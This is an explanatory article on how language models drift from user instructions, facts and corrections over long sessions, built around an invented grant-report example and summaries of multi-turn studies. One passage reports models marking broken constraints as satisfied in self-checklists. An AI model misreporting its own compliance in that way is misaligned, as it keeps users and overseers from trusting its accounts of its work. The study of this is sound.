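# Detecting loss of fidelity in long language model sessions

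## What goes wrong in long sessions and why it is easy to miss

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text they have received so far. People use them for work that takes many rounds of back-and-forth, such as drafting a report or building software. A session is one continuous exchange, including any summaries that replace earlier parts of it, and a turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Fidelity is agreement between what the model writes and the instructions, facts and corrections the user has given during the session. Drift is any departure from fidelity, whether or not it contradicts anything the model says.

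Drift shows up as four signs:

- The model follows an instruction in some replies and ignores it in others.
- A name, number or other detail changes although nobody asked for the change and the model does not mention it. This is an unacknowledged change.
- A correction holds for a while and then lapses, and the old value comes back.
- A guess or hedged remark returns later as a settled fact, a process known as hardening.

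### An invented example

Take an invented session of 60 turns in which a user drafts a grant report with a model. In the first turn the user names the project lead, Marta Kowalczyk, gives the number of participants as 312, and asks for all amounts in euros. At turn 15 the user wonders how many people helped out at the events. The model has no figure to go on and guesses "perhaps 40 volunteers". At turn 20 the user corrects the venue from Leeds to York, the model acknowledges it, and the next few drafts have York. Near the end the user asks for a closing summary and gets this:

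> The project concluded with a well-attended showcase in Leeds, where project lead Marta Kowalska presented the year's results to partners and funders. In all, 321 participants took part, supported by a team of 40 trained volunteers. Venue hire came to £4,200, comfortably within the €5,500 set aside for it, and the remaining funds went towards travel bursaries.

The paragraph reads well but contains all four faults. Leeds has reappeared. Kowalczyk has become Kowalska, another ordinary Polish surname, and 312 has become 321. The paragraph omits "perhaps" from the statement about the volunteers and now describes them as trained. It also gives one amount in euros and the other in pounds. A careful reader could suspect only the currency fault from the paragraph alone, and would find the others only by comparing the paragraph with the earlier turns.

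### Fidelity, fluency and truth

Fluency is how well the prose reads, and the paragraph is fluent. Truth depends on the facts in the world, and a statement can be true or faithful to the session without being both. If the venue really did send an invoice for £4,200, the sentence about venue hire is true but still breaks the instruction about euros. If the user mistyped at the start and the real attendance was 302, a draft that gives 312 is faithful to the session but false.

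Ordinary fact-checking is of limited use for detecting drift. No reference work lists how many people attended a small project in York, and finding a Marta Kowalska through a search engine doesn't show whether the reply matches the session. An assessor has to compare the reply with the session itself. Errors already in the session also matter, but they are a separate problem.

### How earlier replies become input

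The reason drift can build on itself lies in how a session works. At each turn the software around the model assembles the conversation so far and feeds it in, and the model writes its next reply from that. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn exchanges, put this formally. If $q_t$ is the input at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the reply, the history before the reply is

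$$h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_t),$$

and the model draws $r_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed weights and $z_t$ for optional extras such as retrieved documents or stored notes. The model's own replies sit in $h_t$ alongside the user's messages. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, sets a limit on all this. When the history outgrows it, the software has to cut something, fetch only selected parts, or put a shorter summary in place of the earlier turns, which is called compaction.

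In the grant session, the guess about volunteers enters the history at turn 15 as text much like any other. The correction at turn 20 adds a sentence about York but deletes nothing, so every earlier draft that mentions Leeds is still there. If one draft misspells a surname, the model could use either spelling in any later reply.

Experiments show that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them on every turn to add a new word's number to a running total. They inserted varying numbers of false totals into the record of the model's previous answers. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error. With a clean record, three very large models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct)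 were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at the same turn fell when the record contained more false totals, so session length cannot explain the difference.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. But reasoning does not always prevent the problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by showing them one or two failed solutions to a problem, telling them to check the attempts, and asking for a new solution. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a single failed attempt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. Stronger models were affected much less. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's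 accuracy did not change, though GPT-5 lost about six points on another competition set. Even when the failed attempt was labelled as wrong, accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks.

The two results are compatible. With a running total, a model can do the new addition without reconsidering its old ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed the model a flawed attempt at the same problem. Revising a grant report is closer to the second case, since the user wants the model to improve the flawed draft.

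When a correction lapses, the history contains two values for the same item. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of such conflicts on five small open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input hid a sentence giving a secret code for a common noun, and the model had to complete the code. Neutral filler hardly affected accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or better up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy across the five models was 97% to 100% when no other sentence gave the noun a different code, and 25% to 52% when at least one did.

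Liu's explanation runs through attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text when it produces the next token. Every piece of earlier text gets a score. If the right sentence scores $s_0$ and the $n$ other pieces score $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the right sentence receives the share

$$A = \frac{\exp(s_0)}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \exp(s_i)}.$$

A few near-copies of the right sentence can add much more to the denominator than a thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores. The measured share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in performance, while (log) length accounted for at most 8%.

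This finding may not fully apply to the Leeds and York example. As Liu describes the task, nothing tells the model which of two conflicting codes is right, so part of the drop is what guessing would produce. A user who writes that the venue is York has told the model which one is right, and larger models may well handle that better. Still, the finding suggests that ten old drafts with Leeds in them are probably more of a threat to the correction than ten turns of unrelated chat about formatting.

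### Why the prose does not change

A model that has lost track of the facts will probably not sound as if it has. It continues the text it has received, and 50 turns of polished report-writing make more polished report-writing likely. The model can therefore match the style of the earlier turns while getting details wrong. "Leeds" fits the sentence about the showcase as well as "York" does, and a wrong surname is as grammatical as the right one.

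Repetition may even remove a model's earlier uncertainty. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the history as if the model had given them, then sampled 50 new answers per question. They measured the spread of the new answers by entropy, which is 2 when four options are equally common and 0 when the model always picks the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 with no history to 0.20 after five earlier answers and to 0 after ten. All seven small open models tested gave markedly more uniform answers as the number of earlier answers grew. This statistical confidence need not show in the wording, but a user who asks the same question again and gets the same answer will naturally be somewhat reassured.

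Much larger models also follow text that appears in the history as their own. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 36% of their accuracy on coding problems after five mistaken replies. On controversial questions, the same three models reversed their usual stance in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own previous reply and in 18% when the user voiced it, compared with a baseline of under 5%. This is a little worrying for the grant report, because the model writes most of the text in a long drafting session.

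Some of the change happens where the user is unlikely to look. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's written-out reasoning by 18% on average, and longer additions shortened it by half. Extra chat turns had a similar effect. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, so a user who spot-checks an easy one could find nothing wrong.

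Models differ in how they fail. In 2025 tests that planted misleading near-matches in a long text, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, which is easier to notice than the confident wrong answers that GPT models gave more often.

### "Context rot" and the tests of 2025

The term "context rot" comes from a Hacker News comment by the user Workaccount2, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog on 18 June 2025. Workaccount2 wrote that models "poison their own context" and that output gets worse as distractions and dead ends accumulate, noticeably so at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5. Later that month, in *How to Fix Your Context*, Willison (2025) shared Drew Breunig's narrower term, "context poisoning", for an error that enters the context and that the model then repeatedly refers to. This term describes drift better. "Context rot"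 soon came to mean mostly the effect of length.

That shift owes much to *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber at the company Chroma, which covers tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The researchers held the difficulty of the task fixed while the input grew. In the main experiment, a model had to find one sentence, such as a classmate's tip about writing, among essays or scientific papers. The question and the sentence stayed the same across eight input lengths. Performance fell with length in every experiment, and faster when the question shared less wording and meaning with the answer. Adding one misleading near-match lowered performance further, and adding four lowered it more than adding one. The team also asked 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant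 300 or so. All the model families did better on the short version.

Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects short relevant passages for a model to read instead of the full text, so the result suited its business. However, the company released its code. Liu raises the more substantive objection that the added text in such tests was not neutral. Competing content increased along with length, so the tests cannot separate their effects. Hong and colleagues did not propose a mechanism.

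Newer models have also become better at retrieving information from long inputs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported results on MRCR, a test in which a model must pick out one particular request from several similar ones in a long conversation. With eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the persistent difficulties with long inputs, and for retrieval that seems fair.

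Drafting a report requires more than retrieval, however. The MRCR question tells the model what to find, whereas the user in the grant session asks for a closing summary, and the model has to apply the showcase venue, the currency rule and the right surname unprompted. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent midway through a task as a new goal and lost the original request or earlier constraints. It describes Astra as better in this respect but gives no figure.

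*LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark, tests recall of a stated item separately from tracking of an item that changes. In the tested models, which include Gemma-4 and Kimi-Linear, recall stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while tracking declined smoothly because one missed update is enough to make the result wrong. Even in a small case, such as a venue that changes from Leeds to York at turn 20, a model that is very good at finding sentences can still get the venue wrong.

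## Choosing what to compare the session with

The simplest way for an assessor to check for suspected drift is to compare the session with a reference record, a list kept outside the model of the instructions, facts and corrections in force, each with the turn it came from. Comparing a draft with this record shows whether the draft has departed from the session, but not why, since the model might get the same detail wrong in a fresh chat. To find the cause, the assessor can give the whole task again in a single message, which removes the back-and-forth, or rerun the session with the model's earlier replies replaced by correct ones, which removes only its mistakes. Some tests have a comparison built in. Intent-Eval uses matched controls to study corrections, and in round-trip editing the model makes a change and then reverses it, so the result can be compared with the original document.

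### A record for the grant report

If the user in the invented grant session first gave the venue at turn 4, the record after turn 20 could look like this.

| Item | Value | Source turn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Marta Kowalczyk | 1 | In force |
| Participants | 312 | 1 | In force |
| Currency | All amounts in euros | 1 | In force, whole report |
| Venue | Leeds | 4 | Replaced at turn 20 |
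| Volunteers | "perhaps 40" | 15, model's reply | Guess, never confirmed |
| Venue | York | 20 | In force, correction |

Two of these rows record values that are not in force. The table includes Leeds so that the assessor can recognise the old value if it returns. The row for volunteers keeps the word "perhaps" and notes that the figure came from the model, so the assessor can easily spot the error if "40 trained volunteers" appears later.

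Checking the closing summary against the table takes a minute or two and reveals every fault described earlier. But the table doesn't mention the €5,500 set aside for venue hire or the travel bursaries. The assessor has to search the session itself for those, and if the user never mentioned bursaries, the model added them.

Keeping the record mainly takes attention during the session, along with some judgement, because users don't label their corrections. "Wasn't it York?" could be a correction or a question, and "keep it short" could apply to one draft or to all of them. Copying the user's own words into the value column lets a second reader disagree with the interpretation. A model can draft the record, but it can make the same mistakes there as in the report, so someone still has to check each row against its source turn.

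### The same task in one message

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used the single-message control on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took instructions from existing tests, which normally give a model the whole task at once, and split each into pieces called shards. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours instead of five.

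GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it picked the shard that fitted best and lightly reworded it. The model under test was not told that details would arrive later. Whenever it offered an answer, the software extracted and scored it, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. Each conversation's score was that of its best answer, so a model had several attempts in a split conversation but only one when it received everything in a single message.

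The experiment had three main conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original instruction. In the sharded condition, it received the instruction in pieces, called shards, over several turns. In the concatenated condition, it received all the shards as bullet points in one message. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which might lose information, and the concatenated condition measures how much this lowers scores. The effect was small on average, with concatenated scores at 95.1% of full scores, but weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku scored between 86% and 92%.

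The team tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The six tasks were Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, school maths, table captions, and summaries of about twenty documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, and each instruction was run ten times in every condition, giving more than 200,000 simulated conversations and costing roughly $5,000. All the tasks fitted within 20,000 tokens, and most within 8,000, so length alone, the main concern of Hong and colleagues, is unlikely to explain the results.

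### Aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of one instruction give ten scores $S_1, \dots, S_{10}$ between 0 and 100. Laban and colleagues summarise them with three numbers:

$$P = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

$P$ is the average score. $A$, or aptitude, is roughly the score of a run that goes well. $U$, or unreliability, is the gap between the scores of a run that goes well and one that goes badly.

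Suppose an assessor runs the grant session ten times and scores each closing summary against the record. The invented scores are 20, 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 95 and 95. The average is 61. The 90th percentile is 95 and the 10th is 20, so aptitude is 95 and unreliability is 75. The assessor then runs the task ten times with everything in one message and gets 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, 95 and 95. The average rises to 91.5 and unreliability falls to 10, but aptitude is still 95. The long session's best runs were just as good, so its lower average comes entirely from its other runs.

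This is why one run of a session proves little about the model. Someone who had drawn a single score at random from the first set would have had a 40% chance of seeing 80 or more and might have stopped there. Similarly, a model that loses a correction in 30% of runs will still keep it in three runs out of three about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$), and it takes nine runs to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Repeated runs help determine whether the model can be relied on, or whether the conversation caused the fault. One comparison with the record is enough to check the user's current draft, which is wrong if it mentions Leeds.

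The unreliability figure is crude for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, as in four of the six here. On a given instruction, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and one that succeeds in three both have an unreliability of 100.

### What splitting the instructions did

Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the instruction was split into shards than when the models received it in full. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the full instruction, 86.5 with the concatenated shards and 46.0 when the shards arrived one at a time. Aptitude dropped by only about 15%, while unreliability, the gap between a good and a bad run of the same instruction, rose by 112% and averaged 50 points in split conversations.

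Strong models lost the consistency that had set them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 with single messages to 50 over a conversation, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 49 to 56. A model that answers single messages consistently can evidently be erratic over a conversation, even a short one. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two parts produced most of the effect.

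Translation was the one exception. When each message added two more sentences of a document to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. Each sentence could be translated more or less on its own. A grant report falls in between, since a paragraph on venue hire can stand alone but the closing summary has to draw on everything.

The researchers looked through the logs for causes and found four patterns:

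- *Answering too early.* On the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the opening fifth averaged 30.9. Where the first attempt came in the final fifth, the average was 64.4.
- *Building on old answers.* Answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from full instructions.
- *Neglecting the middle.* In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of citations were to documents supplied at that turn and 13% to those from turn 1, but only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3.
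- *Writing too much.* On five of the six tasks, runs with the longest replies scored lower than runs with the shortest.

These are correlations, because nobody forced a model to wait or to write less. An early answer could partly be a sign of a run that was going badly anyway. The closest thing to a test was adding a sentence that told GPT-4o the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. Its average over four tasks went from 59.1 to 60.2.

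### Recaps and lower temperature

Laban and colleagues tested two remedies that remind the model of everything the user has said. In one, the model received a final message with every shard restated, a statement that its answers so far were wrong, and a request to try again. In the other, the simulated user repeated all the earlier shards at every turn. The averages below are for the code, database, maths and software-command tasks.

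| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated shards | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, with recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Sharded, with earlier shards repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss and a little less of GPT-4o-mini's. It contains the same information as the concatenated message, and it comes after earlier attempts that could already have earned full marks. If the old conversation did no harm, recap scores should have been at least as high as concatenated ones. Instead, they were 14 points lower for GPT-4o and 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the earlier conversation can still hurt a model's performance even after the model has been told everything again.

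The researchers therefore advise users to have the model collect all their requirements and to paste the result into a new session. In the grant example, the rows in force would work better than the model's list, because a person has checked them. The message pasted into the new session also serves as the single-message control. If ten fresh summaries written from it nearly all include York and Kowalczyk, the long history probably caused the problem. If they still use pounds, the model has trouble with the currency instruction itself.

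Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, reduced GPT-4o's unreliability less in split conversations than on full instructions. Going from 1 to 0 cut it from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions. In split conversations, lowering both the model and the simulated user from 1 to 0 cut it from 41.0 to 29.7. Language models do not produce exactly the same text every time even at zero, and a small difference in an early reply changes what the model reads in every later turn.

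### Do newer models still get lost?

All 15 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The study won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The award committee discussed the models' age and judged that the conclusions and method remained relevant to the best current models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

Later measurements mostly confirm them, but the effect is smaller. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had run the six tasks on newer models. The loss was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. They class 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a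 fifth or less of the original effect remains. They class trouble with multi-turn instructions as weakened but still present.

Systems also differ widely from the average. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied similar controls to models that answer using retrieved documents. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was reworded into conversational clues, before the clues were spread over several turns. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it as the conversation went on, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. So neither 39% nor 33% is a safe estimate for any particular model, and it is better to run the control on the model being used.

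### Simulated users and real ones

A more basic objection is that real users don't talk like the simulated user, which gives one small fact per message and always supplies everything by the end. Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are not representative and describe the experiment as a controlled stress test. They also checked the simulator by hand and found that its errors disadvantaged the tested model in under 2% of conversations.

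They expect real sessions to go worse, since real users misunderstand things, give up, or want something impossible. That is plausible, but I'm not sure of it, because real users often object when they see a wrong assumption in a draft, and the simulated user rarely did. According to The Decoder, Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause steeper drops. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested changing requests on models including GPT 5.1, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It reports relative drops of up to roughly 30%, and much worse results for some coding agents that ran out of permitted steps. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but apart from those agents, the drops don't look clearly steeper.

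Tests with real questions can't separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the questions, because a follow-up may be harder than the question before it. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses conversations built from real patient questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. These falls make it harder to attribute the whole effect to simulation, but artificial conversations are still useful because they keep the task the same.

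### Correct history and the model's own history

The single-message control removes both the user's gradual disclosure and the model's earlier replies. To separate their effects, an assessor can keep the conversation and change only the model's replies. Sinha and colleagues did this by inserting false totals. In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) inserted correct answers instead.

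The ChronoScope test contains about 1.47 million chains of questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A chain might ask who ran Apple in 1998 and then which products that person oversaw, without repeating the year. As with the euro rule in the grant session, the user states the year once and expects it to hold. The researchers ran nine models with a history of correct answers, with a history of each model's own answers, and with no history. The table gives the share of questions that each of four models answered correctly.

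| Model | Correct history | Own history | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 44.1% | 29.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.6% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

Models did better with a flawed history than with none, because without a history they can't determine which year a follow-up question refers to. Relying on their own earlier answers reduced accuracy more in longer chains. On the last question of a two-question chain, ChatGPT-4's accuracy was 52% with a correct history and 35% with its own answers. With five questions, the figures were 53% and 12%. No model got more than 1.5% of chains entirely right when it worked from its own answers.

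A correct history also supplies knowledge, so the gap can't be put down entirely to models being misled by their mistakes. If a model doesn't know who ran Apple in 1998, the corrected history gives it the name, which makes the follow-up question easier. Even with a correct history, ChatGPT-4 gave today's answer 16% of the time when the right answer for the past year in question was different, compared with 22% when it worked from its own replies. The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the design is now more useful to an assessor than the percentages.

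In a quiz, the correct answers come from the database. In the grant session, someone would have to correct every earlier draft by hand, using software that can edit the history, so this comparison takes the most work of the three. An easier version keeps only the user's messages. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which leaving out all of a model's earlier replies sometimes did no harm to the conversation. This could work well for the closing summary, because it would remove the guess about volunteers and the old drafts that mention Leeds. It would not work for a request to shorten the second paragraph, because that paragraph would be removed too.

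## Checking whether instructions are still followed

The reference record lists the instructions in force. For each one, the assessor marks the turns where it applies, scores only the replies at those turns, and plots the scores against turn number. If $a_t$ is 1 when the instruction applies at turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $f_t$ is 1 when the reply follows it, the compliance rate over a stretch of the session is

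$$C = \frac{\sum_t a_t f_t}{\sum_t a_t}.$$

Many instructions apply to only some replies, so the compliance rate depends on which replies are counted. Suppose 12 of the 60 replies in the grant session mention money, and 8 of those give every amount in euros. Compliance with the euro rule is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Scoring all 60 replies would count the 48 that mention no money as successes and give 93%.

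### Lost or followed intermittently

Two different faults can produce the same rate of 67%. The table shows the currency used in each of the 12 replies, alongside an invented session for comparison.

| Turn | Grant session | Comparison session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | € | € |
| 9 | € | € |
| 14 | € | € |
| 18 | £ | € |
| 23 | € | € |
| 27 | € | € |
| 32 | £ | € |
| 38 | € | € |
| 43 | € | £ |
| 49 | £ | £ |
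| 54 | € | £ |
| 60 | € and £ | £ |

In the comparison session the model stops following the rule, using euros in the first eight replies and in none of the last four. If four failures fell at random among 12 replies, they would be the last four only once in 495 times, so something very probably changed around turn 40. In the grant session the model follows the rule intermittently. It gets three of the first four replies right, three of the next four and two of the last four, which is too small a difference to show a trend. Twelve replies are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since 8 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 86%.

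If the model has stopped following a rule altogether, the rule may have dropped out of its input, for example because a summary omitted it, and restating the rule may be enough. If the model follows the rule only some of the time, a few good replies in a row are weak evidence that it will keep doing so. The assessor then has to check every reply the rule applies to, such as every reply that mentions money if the rule is about money.

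One way to check whether a model still follows its instructions is to ask it what they are. Kruthof (2026) tested whether this works in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models each wrote proposals from research briefs with five to eight firm constraints. A simulated user then pushed them to improve each proposal over six turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a copy of the conversation, so that the question could not influence the original.

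The restatements were 97% accurate, but the proposals often departed from the same constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 restated the constraints correctly but still stretched or broke at least one in 7.9% of runs, the lowest share of any model, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 93.4%, the highest. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus classed about nine in ten of the failing runs as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 37% of the runs they checked from these conversations, compared with 8% of proposals written in a single reply.

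The final prompt asked the models for a checklist. When a checklist included a constraint that the draft had broken, five commercial models marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases and never flagged a breach. A model that can't restate a rule has probably lost it, but if it can, the assessor still has to read the draft to see whether the rule was followed.

### Compliance over 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, the largest turn-by-turn measurement, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took instructions from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and kept those that apply to almost any request. They dropped instructions that models tend to follow without being told. An assessor should check for this too, by running a few similar requests without the instruction. For example, if a model uses euros without being told to, a perfect score on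 an instruction to use euros is no evidence that the instruction still affects its answers.

The team tested 11 models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-oss. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best.

| Instructions | Average fall, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | 12% at most |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
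| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

A reply counted as a success only if it satisfied every instruction in force. The 63% figure therefore compares replies under one instruction with replies under three, and some of the fall would occur even if the model followed each instruction as reliably as before. But once all three instructions were in force, conversations that had received them one at a time scored lower than those that had all three from the start, so adding instructions gradually seems to reduce adherence in itself. Scoring each instruction separately avoids mistaking the stricter test for a decline in reliability.

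The judge model, GPT-oss-120B, also affects the numbers. In a test on answers written to follow or break an instruction, it caught 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the compliant answers. A model that always followed instructions would appear to fail about one time in nine. This error probably lowers the whole curve without making it much steeper.

Training can reduce the decline in instruction following, at least over short conversations. In *When Instructions Change* (2026), the score of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 52.3 over five turns, while a version trained on conversations with changing instructions fell from 76.8 to 64.2. The score of a trained 32-billion-parameter model changed by only 4.2 points.

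Plotting compliance against turn number works poorly for coding agents, which may take hundreds of steps in response to one message. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) instead plots it against the position of each function the agent writes in the session. For a report, the equivalent measure would be the number of paragraphs written.

### Why a check for contradictions is not enough

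A program that looks for contradictions can miss a broken instruction. The rows in force in the grant record (the lead is Kowalczyk, the venue is York, and amounts are in euros) are consistent with one another, so checking the record alone finds no contradiction, even if the closing summary violates all of them.

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, measured the two kinds of error separately. The test has 816 problems in which the model schedules events, seats people round a table or solves a logic grid. Each problem runs for four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three rules, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday". Software extracts the rules into a running list $L_t$, and a solver, a program that can determine whether a set of rules has a solution, makes two checks at every turn:

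- *Contradiction:* no arrangement satisfies all the rules in $L_t$.
- *Drift:* some arrangement satisfies $L_t$, but the model's answer $A_t$ does not.

When a check failed, the software sent the model the type of error and allowed up to two retries. For a contradiction, it also sent a smallest set of conflicting rules. This repair method beat the best of the other methods for every model, by 1.8 to 15 percentage points. Almost all the remaining errors were drift.

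| Model | Correct turns after repair | Errors left | Of which drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 3,970 | 3,970 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.2% | 3,504 | 3,438 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.7% | 1,775 | 1,774 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.7% | 2,117 | 2,115 |

The share of 98% to 100% is largely due to the design. Kawada generated only problems whose rules can all hold together, so the list could become contradictory only if the software extracted a rule wrongly. Contradictions were rare even before repair. Across all attempts, the solver raised 219 alarms for contradiction and over 34,000 for drift. Real users sometimes give conflicting instructions, so their sessions would contain more contradictions. Still, a consistent list of rules doesn't show that the reply obeys them.

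I doubt that forgetting explains most of the remaining errors, which Kawada describes as forgotten commitments. The retry prompts included the list of rules, and Qwen3-8B still fixed only 4% of its drift errors, while gpt-oss-20b fixed a third.

The decline over turns may also simply reflect the growing number of rules, since there are roughly ten times as many at turn 10 as at turn 1. With repair, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10, and Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%. If a model broke each rule independently and at a constant rate, its expected accuracy at turn 10 would be about $0.93^{10} \approx 48\%$ for gpt-oss-120b and $0.72^{10} \approx 4\%$ for Qwen3-8B, close to the measured values. So the models may have become only slightly worse, if at all, at following any single rule. Putting the running list of rules into every prompt, without repair, did not prevent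 the decline either, and gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at turn 10 was still only 36% of its accuracy at turn 1.

### The equilibrium model

Whether drift keeps growing is a matter of dispute. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a finite level. They compare the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the same history and the original goal. If $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference assign to possible outputs $y$ at turn $t$, the drift is

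$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. It then changes from turn to turn as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic change at the current level of drift, $\eta_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t \ge 0$ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero.

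The argument assumes that $g_t$ is monotone, that the noise never exceeds some limit $\epsilon$, and that the distance from $D^*$ shrinks on average by a factor $\lambda < 1$ each turn. Without reminders, it follows that

$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

The effect of the starting point fades and only the noise remains. Suppose the systematic change is $2 - 0.5D_t$. Drift that starts at 0 goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. A reminder that subtracts 0.5 every turn lowers the equilibrium from 4 to 3. These results depend mostly on the assumption about $\lambda$, which already implies that something pulls drift back.

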